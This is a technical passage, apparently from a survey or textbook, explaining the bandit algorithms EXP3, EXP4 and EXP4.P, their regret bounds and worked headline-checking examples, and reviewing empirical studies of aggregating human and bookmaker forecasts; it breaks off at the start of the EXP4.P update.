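A doctor who prescribes one of three treatments sees how the patient does on that treatment, but never finds out how the patient would have done on the other two. This is called bandit feedback. If colleagues gave advice beforehand, the doctor can judge only those who recommended the chosen treatment, so Hedge can't update the weights of the others. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace bandit problems to a 1933 paper in which Thompson asked which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial.

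Counting unseen losses as 0 makes the actions that the website seldom takes look better than they are. If it takes an action one time in ten, it records only about a tenth of that action's true total loss. An expert who always recommends rarely chosen actions would soon have the most weight.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995), in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, divided each observed loss by the probability of having observed it, to correct for seeing only the chosen option's result. They assumed nothing about how the results arise, as if the casino's owner could set every machine's payout at will in each round. The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), has much better bounds.

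### Estimating losses that nobody saw

The method is easiest to see without any experts. *EXP3*, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", keeps a weight for each of $K$ actions and draws an action at random, with probability proportional to weight. Let $q_t(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in round $t$, $A_t$ the action that EXP3 draws, and $\ell_t(a)$ the loss that action $a$ has or would have had. The estimated loss of action $a$ is

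$$\hat\ell_t(a) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(a)/q_t(a) & \text{if } a = A_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

EXP3 then applies Hedge's update to these estimates, treating the actions as the experts.

Suppose an action has a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 0.5. One time in five, EXP3 takes it and estimates its loss at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The other four times the estimate is 0. On average that makes 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which is the true loss. The same cancellation works for any action with a positive probability:

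$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell_t(a)] = q_t(a)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a)}{q_t(a)} + (1-q_t(a))\cdot 0 = \ell_t(a).$$

An estimate that is right on average is called *unbiased*, and dividing by the probability is called *importance weighting*. This technique requires the adversary to set the losses before the draw.

A single estimate is usually far off. In the example it is either 0 or 2.5, which isn't a possible loss. EXP3 relies on these errors cancelling out over many rounds.

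Importance weighting gives the aggregator a second reason to randomise. Weighted majority randomised so that a forger couldn't predict its verdict. Here, an aggregator that always took the favourite action would give the other actions zero probability and never learn about them.

### How EXP4 works

EXP3 competes with the best single action. *EXP4*, whose name adds "using expert advice", competes with the best expert. Each expert spreads a total probability of 1 over the $K$ actions, and an expert who is sure puts all of it on one action. The advice can depend on earlier rounds in any way. In the form that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give, a round goes like this:

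1. *Advice.* Each expert $i$ states a probability $\xi_{t,i}(a)$ for every action $a$.
2. *Mixing.* The aggregator averages the advice, using the experts' shares of the total weight, $p_{t,i}$, as in Hedge. The probability of action $a$ is $q_t(a) = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,\xi_{t,i}(a)$.
3. *Action.* It draws an action $A_t$ from these probabilities and sees the loss $\ell_t(A_t)$.
4. *Estimate.* It divides that loss by $q_t(A_t)$.
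5. *Charge.* It charges each expert the estimate times the probability that the expert had put on the action:

$$\hat\ell_{t,i} = \xi_{t,i}(A_t)\,\frac{\ell_t(A_t)}{q_t(A_t)}.$$

6. *Update.* It multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\hat\ell_{t,i}}$.

The charges are also unbiased. Expert $i$'s charge, averaged over the draw, is $\sum_a \xi_{t,i}(a)\,\ell_t(a)$, the average loss the website would have had if it had followed expert $i$ alone.

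Suppose the website can show a headline as normal, add a warning or remove it, and gets advice from Ana, Ben and Cleo. The example covers two full rounds. The learning rate is 0.5, which is far too high for a long game but makes the changes easy to see. The columns for the three actions hold the probabilities, and the website's row is the weighted average of the rows above it.

| Headline 1 | Share of weight | Show | Warn | Remove | Charge | Weight afterwards |
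|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 33.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.799 |
| Ben | 33.3% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.549 |
| Cleo | 33.3% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.928 |
| **Website** | | **0.3** | **0.4** | **0.3** | | |

The website draws "warn" and has a loss of 0.6, so the estimated loss of a warning is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Ben put 0.8 on a warning, so his charge is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Ana's is 0.45 and Cleo's is 0.15. The average of the three charges, weighted by the experts' shares, is 0.6, which equals the website's loss. This equality holds in every round, and the proof below uses it.

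| Headline 2 | Share of weight | Show | Warn | Remove | Charge | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35.1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.799 |
| Ben | 24.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.62 | 0.245 |
| Cleo | 40.8% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.811 |
| **Website** | | **0.533** | **0.282** | **0.186** | | |

This time EXP4 draws "remove", which had a probability of only 0.186, and the loss is 0.5. The estimated loss of removal is about 2.70. Ben, who favoured removal, has an estimated loss of 1.62, and his share of the weight drops from 24% to 13%. Ana and Cleo now have 43% and 44%.

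Ben loses almost half his influence after one middling result because the website took an action it rarely takes. Had it drawn "show" instead, the algorithm would have charged him only for the 0.2 he put on that action. Ana's charge of 0 doesn't mean that her advice was good, since nobody knows how showing the headline or adding a warning would have gone. In this form of the algorithm, weights change only when the loss is above 0, because a loss of 0 makes every charge 0.

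### Why the regret is at most $\sqrt{2TK \ln N}$

The proof tracks the total weight $W_t$, as for Hedge, with the charges in place of the losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove the result with a potential function, and the argument here is an equivalent one. In each round

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\hat\ell_{t,i}} \le 1 - \eta\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\hat\ell_{t,i} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\hat\ell_{t,i}^{\,2},$$

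because $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for every $x \ge 0$. The first sum on the right is the weighted average of the charges, which equals the aggregator's own loss $\ell_t(A_t)$.

Now take logarithms, use $\ln(1+u) \le u$, and add up over all rounds. As before, the final total weight is at least the weight of any one expert $k$. With $L$ for the aggregator's total loss and $\hat L_k$ for the sum of expert $k$'s charges, this gives

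$$L \le \hat L_k + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\hat\ell_{t,i}^{\,2}.$$

At the start, nothing is known about which expert is best, so each has only $1/N$ of the total weight. This is where the $\ln N$ comes from, as in Hedge.

$K$ comes from the last sum, which measures how widely the estimates vary. Since probabilities and losses are at most 1, the square of a charge is at most $\xi_{t,i}(A_t)/q_t(A_t)^2$. Averaging over the experts turns $\xi_{t,i}(A_t)$ into $q_t(A_t)$, so the sum for one round is at most $1/q_t(A_t)$. This can be enormous if the aggregator happens to draw an unlikely action, but it does so rarely. On average over the draw,

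$$\sum_a q_t(a)\cdot\frac{1}{q_t(a)} = K.$$

Each action adds exactly 1, however unlikely it is, because the size of the estimate and the chance of needing it cancel. (An action that no expert recommends has a probability of zero, drops out of the sum and costs nothing.)

Averaging both sides over all the draws also turns $\hat L_k$ into expert $k$'s true expected loss, since the charges are unbiased. What remains is

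$$\overline{R}_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2},$$

where $\overline{R}_T$ is the pseudo-regret. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln N/(KT)}$, and then

$$\overline{R}_T \le \sqrt{2TK\ln N}.$$

Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, state the bound in this form. (In the survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the final formula has $N$ and $K$ the wrong way round, though the proof beneath it is correct.)

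If the adversary fixes the losses and the advice in advance, the pseudo-regret equals the expected regret. The bound still holds only on average over the aggregator's random draws, so a single run can have much higher regret. Later versions of EXP4 were designed to prevent this.

### What the missing feedback costs

Suppose a website uses the advice of 16 checkers to decide whether to publish or hold back each of 1,000 headlines. If it learned the loss of both actions every time, Hedge would guarantee a regret of at most about 37. If it learns only the loss of the action it took, EXP4 guarantees at most about 105. EXP4's best learning rate is 0.053, about a third of Hedge's 0.149, because its information is noisier and it should therefore change the checkers' weights less after each headline.

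EXP4's bound is always $2\sqrt{K}$ times Hedge's. The factor of 2 arises because Hedge's proof relies on losses staying between 0 and 1, whereas EXP4's loss estimates have no upper limit, so its proof needs a cruder inequality. The $\sqrt{K}$ comes from seeing only the result of the chosen action, and Auer and colleagues show that no bandit algorithm can reduce the dependence on $K$ to a logarithm.

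EXP4 needs $4K$ times as many rounds as Hedge to guarantee the same average regret. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.05, the website needs about 550 headlines with full feedback and about 4,400 if it sees only the result of its own choice. With four actions instead of two, the 4,400 becomes about 8,900. Over 100 headlines, the bound for 16 checkers and two actions is 33, a third of the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is weak.

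If $T$ is unknown, the website can use a decreasing learning rate, $\sqrt{\ln N/(tK)}$ in round $t$. The bound then increases by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, as it does for Hedge, to $2\sqrt{TK\ln N}$, or 149 in the example.

### Exploring on purpose

In each round, the original EXP4 ignored the experts with a small probability $\gamma$ and picked one of the $K$ actions at random, each equally likely, a step the version above leaves out. Auer and colleagues explained in 1995 that without this *uniform exploration*, an algorithm could stop taking a good action whose first results were poor and never see its later, better ones.

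The first version also ran Hedge as a ready-made component. Hedge accepted only numbers between 0 and 1, so Auer and colleagues scaled the estimates by $\gamma/K$. Their analysis relied on that range, and the resulting bound on regret grew like $T^{2/3}$. The 2002 algorithm is nearly the same, but its proof tracks the squares of the estimates, as in the argument above, and gives a bound that grows like $\sqrt T$. The table compares the bounds for 16 experts and two actions, with the exploration rate $\gamma$ set to the value recommended for each bound at 1,000 rounds.

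| Version | Headlines decided at random, out of 1,000 | Regret at most, 1,000 rounds | Regret at most, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP4, 1995 | 141 | 421 | 42,100 |
| EXP4, 2002 | 57 | 197 | 6,240 |
| EXP4 without uniform exploration | 0 | 105 | 3,330 |
| Hedge, with full feedback | 0 | 37 | 1,180 |

The 2002 theorem also requires that the panel include a "uniform expert", which gives every action the same probability. It's easy to add one, and the table counts it as the seventeenth expert.

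The original EXP4 needed exploration because Auer and colleagues worked with rewards instead of losses. When an action earns a reward, the experts who backed it gain weight, so the action becomes more likely next time, and an early lucky choice can leave better actions rarely tried. The proof also needs exploration. It uses the inequality $e^x \le 1 + x + (e-2)x^2$, which holds only up to $x = 1$, so the estimates need an upper bound. Uniform exploration provides one by keeping every action's probability at or above $\gamma/K$.

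With losses, taking an action can only lower the weight of the experts who backed it. The other experts gain relative weight, so their actions become more likely without a special rule. The inequality in the proof holds for every $x \ge 0$, so the estimates need no upper bound. A loss is 1 minus a reward, so any website can use the version with losses.

Removing uniform exploration from EXP4 is an improvement for decisions that affect people. The algorithm still chooses at random, but only among actions that at least one expert supports. A doctor could hardly justify assigning one patient in seven a treatment that no colleague had recommended.

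### Why many experts are cheap when actions are few

A more obvious way to handle experts under bandit feedback is to treat each checker as a slot machine. The website could pick one checker at random, follow that checker's recommendation, and update only that checker's weight. This is EXP3 with the checkers as its actions, and its bound is $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. For 16 checkers and 1,000 headlines, the bound is 298, compared with 105 for EXP4. Eldowa and colleagues mention that better bandit algorithms remove the logarithm and reach the order of $\sqrt{TN}$, which still grows with the square root of the number of experts. With 1,000 experts, two actions and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{TN}$ is about 3,160 and EXP4's bound is 526.

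Both methods can choose the action in the same way. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison explain that when each expert names one action, an aggregator can run EXP4 by drawing an expert at random according to weight and following that expert's recommendation. The methods differ only in which experts they penalize afterwards and by how much.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington illustrate this with four equally weighted experts who each recommend an advertisement. Two recommend one ad, and the other two recommend another. The algorithm draws the first expert and shows that expert's ad, and nobody clicks on it. An algorithm that treats experts as slot machines assigns a loss only to the first expert, although the second recommended the same ad. The first expert had a one in four chance of being drawn, so the loss of 1 is divided by one quarter and becomes 4. EXP4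 assigns a loss to both experts who recommended the ad. It divides by the ad's probability of being shown, which is one half, so each expert receives a loss of 2.

Both charges are right on average, but EXP4's varies less. The average squared charge is 4 for the slot-machine method (16, one time in four) and 2 for EXP4 (4, half the time). With 50 experts behind each ad, these would be 100 and 2. The slot-machine estimates get noisier as experts are added, whereas EXP4's noise depends on the number of actions, because EXP4 uses each result to assess every expert who recommended the chosen action.

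If there are more actions than experts, EXP4 is still at least as good. Eldowa and colleagues replace $K$ in the bound by the quantity

$$\mathcal{S} = \sum_a \max_i \xi_i(a),$$

which takes the highest probability that any expert gives each action and adds these up. It is never more than $K$ or $N$, whichever is smaller. Three doctors choosing among 50 drugs count as at most three actions.

They also prove a regret bound that shrinks as the experts become more alike. Suppose Ana always gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and Ben always gives 0.6 and 0.4. Following one or the other can't make much difference, but the standard bound doesn't account for this and is 53 over 1,000 rounds. Replacing $K = 2$ with $\mathcal{S} = 1.1$, the sum of the highest probability given to each action, lowers the bound to 39. Using the difference between the highest and lowest probability for each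 action instead gives $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, which lowers it to 17. If the experts are identical, this last bound is zero.

These sharper bounds apply to experts whose probabilities are known and never change, which is a poor description of people reading headlines.

### Running cost

In each round, EXP4 averages $N$ sets of $K$ probabilities and then updates $N$ weights, so the computation grows in proportion to $N$. For a panel of 36 checkers and four actions, the averaging takes about 150 multiplications and the update a few dozen, which any computer finishes in far less time than a checker needs to read one headline. With human experts, most of the effort goes into obtaining the advice.

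Memory starts to matter when the experts are rules, such as the one that repeats Ana's advice on age and Ben's on everything else. Suppose a website's regret is measured against the best way of assigning one of its three checkers to each topic. Every possible assignment is an expert. With 10 topics there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 experts, which is manageable. With 20 topics there are about 3.5 billion, and their weights take up 28 gigabytes. With 30 topics the weights would take up 1.6 million gigabytes. The regret bound grows slowly, since $\ln N$ is proportional to the number of topics. For four actions and 10,000 headlines, the bound is 937 with 10 topics and 1,624 with 30.

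The extra experts also raise the regret bound, which is 296 for Ana, Ben and Cleo alone over the same 10,000 headlines. Going by the guarantees, the 59,049 assignments are worth including only if the best of them beats the best single checker by more than 0.064 per headline.

For assignments like these, the website can instead run a separate copy of EXP4 for each topic. Each copy has three weights, so 30 topics need only 90. Zhou analyses this approach for EXP3, with one copy per context. The same calculation gives a bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$ here as well, where $N$ counts all the assignments, provided that each copy has the right learning rate for its topic.

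The shortcut fails for rules that don't split into independent parts, such as all decision trees of a certain size that take the headline's wording as input. EXP4 has to keep a weight for every such rule, and there are usually an enormous number of them. Zhou lists two later algorithms, RandomizedUCB and ILOVETOCONBANDITS, that can handle such large classes with regret of the same order as EXP4's. But they assume that the losses come from a fixed random process, so their guarantees don't hold against a forger who adapts to the website.

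## First tests on human forecasters, and the strength of the plain average, 2006 onwards

Weighted majority, Hedge and EXP4 all have guarantees relative to the best expert. A website with a panel of checkers also has to consider the plain average, which always gives everyone the same weight. The average has no such guarantee, because enough poor forecasters can drag it down, but on the records of real people it has often matched or beaten methods that learn weights.

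### A football contest

*An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2006) used forecasts from ProbabilitySports, an internet contest about American football. Before each game, contestants stated the probability $p$ that a given team would win. Their score was $100 - 400(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost. An answer of 0.5 always scores 0, while an answer of 0.9 scores 96 if the team wins and −224 if it loses.

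This is the squared loss, scaled so that 400 points equal one unit of loss, and it rewards contestants for stating what they believe. Only the top few won prizes, though, so some may have gambled with their forecasts. The data cover 1,319 games in the five seasons from 2000 to 2004, or just over 250 a season. The number of contestants grew from 625 to 2,231, so every season had far more experts than rounds.

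Dani and colleagues compared the plain average with these methods, among others:

- *Learned weights.* This is the exponential weighting of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. In its better variant, contestants who skip a game keep their relative weight.
- *Top 30.* This averages the 30 contestants with the best scores so far.
- *Simulated market.* Contestants bet against each other, and the accurate ones grow richer and so gain influence.
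- *Variance.* This estimates how noisy each contestant's forecasts are.

They also tried standard machine-learning classifiers, such as decision trees and support vector machines.

Nothing consistently picked the winner more often than the plain average. In 2003 the average was wrong about 31.1% of the games, compared with 32.2% for the season's top-scoring contestant and 39.0% for the rule "the home team wins". There was more room to improve the quality of the probabilities, as the season scores show.

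| Season | Contestants | Best contestant | Plain average | Learned weights | Top 30 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 625 | 3,185 | 2,561 | 2,875 | 2,864 | 2,979 |
| 2001 | 786 | 3,445 | 2,574 | 2,644 | 2,589 | 2,660 |
| 2002 | 1,257 | 3,339 | 2,562 | 2,505 | 2,529 | 2,627 |
| 2003 | 1,969 | 4,218 | 3,298 | 3,442 | 3,731 | 3,498 |
| 2004 | 2,231 | 3,747 | 3,371 | 3,346 | 2,986 | 3,456 |

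Learned weights beat the average in three seasons out of five, but this overstates their advantage. Dani and colleagues used the 2000 to 2003 seasons to choose the settings for most of the methods, so only 2004 is a clean test. In that season, Variance was the only one of seven adaptive methods to beat the average. Over all the experiments, which included college basketball and periods of several years, Variance won 9 times out of 11, but by small margins. The 85 points it gained in 2004 come to about 0.2 units of loss over the whole season, or less than 0.001 per game.

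The Variance algorithm assumes that every game has a true probability and that contestants report it with random errors, larger for some people than for others. It starts with the plain average as its estimate of the true probabilities, measures the typical distance $\sigma_i$ of each contestant's forecasts from that estimate, and weights the contestant by $1/\sigma_i^2$. It then repeats both steps with the weighted average as the new estimate. A contestant usually 0.1 away from the estimate gets four times the weight of one usually 0.2 away.

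This calculation never uses the outcomes of the games, which Dani and colleagues find peculiar. Ignoring the outcomes may be an advantage in a short season, because a run of lucky guesses can't raise anyone's weight. Dani and colleagues attribute the uneven results of learned weights to aggressive forecasters who gained a lot of weight by doing well in the early games and then lost points later.

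### Why the average was a strong rival

The median contestant finished below zero in every season and would have done better by answering 0.5 each time. Most contestants knew something about football but gave extreme probabilities too often. Averaging their forecasts corrects this. Suppose one contestant says 0.95 and another says 0.25, and the team wins. They score 99 and −125, an average of −13, but their average forecast of 0.6 scores 36. Even the average forecast of the contestants who finished the 2004 season below zero scored 2,717 points, enough for 62nd place out of 2,231.

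The theoretical guarantee is weak in this contest. For the squared loss, Vovk's algorithm keeps regret to at most $(\ln N)/2$, and no method can guarantee less. In contest points the limit is $200 \ln N$, which is 1,288 points for 625 contestants and 1,542 for 2,231. The plain average finished between 376 and 920 points behind the best contestant, so an aggregator could have stayed within this limit and still done worse than the plain average in every season.

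Dani and colleagues suggest running an experts algorithm on a few simple methods instead of on the contestants. With only the plain average and Variance as its experts, Vovk's algorithm would finish at most 139 points behind the better of the two. That guarantee is much more useful, although in three of the five seasons the two methods were less than 139 points apart, so either one alone would have met it.

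### Bookmakers

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, tested a panel for which the guarantee was tight. Their experts were bookmakers, eight for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. Betting odds can be converted into probabilities. If a bookmaker pays 2, 3.5 and 4 times the stake for a home win, a draw and an away win, the inverses are 0.5, 0.286 and 0.25. These add up to slightly more than 1 because of the bookmaker's margin, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24.

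The *Brier loss* adds up the squared errors over all possible results. A forecast of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 loses 3/8 if the first result happens. For this loss, Vovk and Zhdanov proved that the aggregating algorithm, with a learning rate of 1, never falls more than $\ln N$ behind the best expert, and that no method can guarantee a smaller gap. With two possible results, the Brier loss is twice the squared loss used above, so the limit is also twice as large. The table gives the largest gap at any time between each method's loss and that of the bookmaker who was best up to then.

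| | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit for Vovk's algorithm | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Vovk's algorithm | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Hedge, with the best setting in hindsight | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Following the bookmaker with the best record | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Plain average | 2.54 | 3.79 |

Here the plain average did worse than the guaranteed limit, so the guarantee was useful. The bookmakers were a much easier panel than the football contestants. They set prices for a living, and nearly all of them did it well throughout. There were also over 800 matches per football bookmaker, compared with less than half a game per contestant in a season of the contest.

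The bound also depends on the loss function. With the distance loss, the Hedge bound for eight experts and 6,473 matches would be 82, compared with the limit of 2.08 here.

Even so, there was little to gain from weighting the bookmakers well, since they were good forecasters who mostly agreed. The plain average's gap of 3.79 over all the tennis matches comes to less than 0.0004 per match.

Vovk and Zhdanov also found that the learning rate with the best guarantee does not always perform best. They tried a simpler algorithm, which predicts the weighted average of the odds and has a looser guarantee. In tennis, its largest gap was 2.45 at the rate that minimised the guaranteed bound, but only 1.11 at a rate of 1, for which that guarantee no longer holds.

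### Noise in a track record

Long before these experiments, economists had repeatedly found that simple averages do better than sophisticated weights, a finding they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this research, the usual explanation is that an aggregator has to estimate weights from past errors, and the estimates are noisy. Equal weights are slightly wrong, but they avoid this noise because they don't have to be estimated.

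Suppose that Ana and Ben forecast inflation every quarter. Their errors are independent and average out to zero, with a variance of 1 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben. If Ana gets weight $w$ and Ben $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$w^2 \cdot 1 + (1-w)^2 \cdot 1.2.$$

This has a minimum of 0.545, at $w = 1.2/2.2 = 0.545$. Equal weights give 0.550, so knowing their skills perfectly would improve the forecast by less than 1%.

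If the aggregator estimates both variances from $n$ past quarters, and the errors follow a bell curve, its weight will typically differ from the best weight, $w$, by about $2w(1-w)/\sqrt{n}$. With 20 quarters that is 0.11, whereas equal weights are off by only 0.045. The estimated weights then give a combined variance of about 0.573 on average, worse than with equal weights. They need about 119 quarters, or thirty years, to do as well as equal weights.

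The answer changes quickly when the forecasters differ more.

| Variance of Ben's errors (Ana's is 1) | Combined variance, best weights | Combined variance, equal weights | Quarters before learned weights catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 119 |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 7 |

The economists' results follow the same logic. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work by Smith and Wallis, who showed that estimated weights are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. It also cites Elliott, who calculated that the largest possible gain from ideal weights is often too small to make up for the estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in their forecasts is meaningful.

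Real panels are harder to combine than Ana and Ben's forecasts because forecasters' errors are correlated, and a panel of 36 has 630 pairs whose correlations might be useful for aggregation. A low learning rate reduces the effect of some of this noise on Hedge, but the recommended rate doesn't depend on how much the experts differ in skill.

Statisticians have a more flexible remedy, which is to pull the weights towards a sensible starting point. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, choose weights that minimise, in one version,

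$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(\mu_i - c)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - s_i)^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is expert $i$'s current forecast, $c$ is the centre of the current forecasts, and $s_i$ is a weight based on past performance. The first sum reduces the influence of anyone far from the others today, much as Variance does, and the second keeps the weights near what the track records suggest. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance.

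Su and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of Walmart sales and on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an American panel whose members come and go. It beat the plain average and weights based only on past performance in both tests, and did consistently well when the current forecasts and the track records had similar influence.

### How much data the best rule needs

Weighted averages are only one way to combine forecasts. An ideal rule would give the best forecast for every possible combination of ratings, including those where Ana and Ben agree but Cleo doesn't. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, asked how many past rounds it takes to learn this rule. In their model the experts state honest probabilities, each based on one of $m$ possible private observations, and every round comes from the same random process.

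To get within an average squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal rule, an aggregator needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{m^{N-2}}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors. With five possible observations and ten experts, $m^{N-2}$ is already about 390,000. Dividing by an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 makes it 39 million. Each extra expert multiplies the number by five.

The number is so large because the experts' observations can be correlated in any way whatever, and the aggregator has to learn the correlations from examples. If the observations are independent once the truth is fixed, the ideal rule has a simple form:

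$$f(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{N-1} \prod_i \frac{1-r_i}{r_i}},$$

where $r_i$ is expert $i$'s probability that the headline is real and $p$ is the share of real headlines overall. The only unknown is $p$. The number of rounds needed falls to the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, however many experts there are. But human checkers read the same news and share blind spots, so their judgments are unlikely to be independent.

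None of this contradicts Hedge's bound, which grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. That bound compares Hedge only with the best single expert, and the ideal rule is much harder to match. The result makes the plain average's success less surprising, since the past studies that Lin and Chen list had between 24 and 100 rounds of data.

### Forecasting tournaments

Weights based on track records have done better in forecasting tournaments, where people answer many questions over several years. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored the best-known tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for political, economic and security events.

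Forecasters who did well in one season of this tournament tended to do well in the next. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared 990 results from forecasters who took part in two consecutive seasons, and found an average correlation of 0.70 between accuracy in one season and accuracy in the next. Their measure also rewards answering more questions, so some of this correlation probably reflects people who stayed active. The same track records had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, so one outcome is much weaker evidence of a person's skill than a whole season.

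When skill is that stable, selecting the best forecasters improves accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, labelled the top 2% of its forecasters each season "superforecasters" and put them in separate teams. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used data from the final season to compare these groups with crowds three times as large. The small groups were more accurate both when they stated probabilities and when they traded in a prediction market. Identifying the superforecasters took several years, thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions.

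Weighting also helped, although usually along with other corrections. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier study of the tournament, found that market prices were more accurate than the simple average of people's stated probabilities. Forecasts from teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to people with better records, discounted old forecasts and recalibrated the result. The study therefore supports using these methods together, but it is hard to say how much weighting by track record added.

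The type of average also matters. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the twenty or ten from the people with the best records in the previous season. This clearly improved the mean, but the median was harder to improve because extreme forecasts already have little effect on it.

#### Getting more from a short record

A forecaster's average score is a crude measure of skill because it also depends on how hard the questions are. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure how much the crowd's forecast improves when a person is included. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 that a headline is real, and it is. Their average is 0.6, with a squared loss of 0.16. The loss would be 0.02 without Cleo and 0.30 without Ana, so Cleo made the crowd's forecast worse and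 Ana made it better.

Budescu and Chen average these contributions over past questions, drop everyone whose average is negative, and weight the rest in proportion to their averages. With 1,233 volunteers forecasting current events, the method beat both equal weights and weights based on people's own scores. It also did well with the European Central Bank's panel of professional forecasters.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, score people without using outcomes. They measure how well each person's forecasts match those of their peers, correct for chance agreement, and average only the forecasts of the top tenth of the panel (or the top ten people, if that is more). On 14 sets of human forecasts, this was more consistently accurate than the plain average. Like the related Variance algorithm, the method assumes that people's errors are independent given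 the truth, so it can reward a mistake that most of the panel shares.

#### Where track records and averages mislead

The plain average does worst when forecasters differ widely in skill. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked human experts and language models to judge new business ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. The best model's judgments had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining them with the best human expert's lowered the correlation to 0.67, and adding weaker judges often made the result worse. The best pair of models reached 0.77, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. The researchers learned which judge was best only after the ventures' results were known.

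A good forecasting record may also fail to carry over to a new subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends weighting people's long-term forecasts about AI by their accuracy on short-term questions. But it also describes Steinhardt's experiment on forecasting AI progress, in which superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The general crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did better, and so did Steinhardt, who knew the field. Weights based on earlier accuracy would have favoured the superforecasters, even though they did worst here.

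## Reliable versions of EXP4 and the least possible regret, 2009 to 2025

For 16 checkers, two actions and 1,000 headlines, EXP4 has a regret of at most 105 on average over its own random draws. But a website runs the algorithm only once. If one run in ten had a regret of 500 and the other nine averaged 61, the average would still be about 105. Regret can also be negative, so a few very good runs can offset some with a regret even higher than 500.

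Bad runs happen because EXP4 divides by small probabilities. Suppose that holding headlines back has gone badly for some time, and the checkers who favour it are down to 0.1% of the weight. Then the situation changes, and holding back now has a loss of 0.2 and publishing a loss of 0.6. With the learning rate of 0.053, EXP4 normally needs about 220 headlines to bring the two actions level again. But if it holds back one of the first of those headlines, it estimates the loss at 0.2/0.001 = 200 and adds that to the total for the checkers who are now right. Publishing needs another 333 headlines, at 0.6 each, to reach the same total. The delay adds about 133 to the regret, more than the entire bound on expected regret.

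Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, point out that EXP4's total regret can be of order $T^{3/4}$, or $T^{-1/4}$ per round. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, where the average bound suggests 100. They wanted a *high-probability bound*, which the regret exceeds with probability at most $\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the user picks.

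Two obvious remedies fail. The website could choose at random among the actions recommended by at least one checker whose record is still plausible. But suppose that on each headline one checker, picked at random, recommends a bad action while the other 35 recommend a good one. All 36 have good records, and the website takes the bad action half the time. It could instead follow a random checker whose record is still plausible, but if one good expert is hidden among more than $2T$ useless ones, it will probably never pick the good one.

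### EXP4.P

The solution of Beygelzimer and colleagues, *EXP4.P*, works with rewards instead of losses and gives each expert a bonus for uncertainty. In the notation used for EXP4, with $\hat y_{t,i}$ for the estimated reward of expert $i$, the update is

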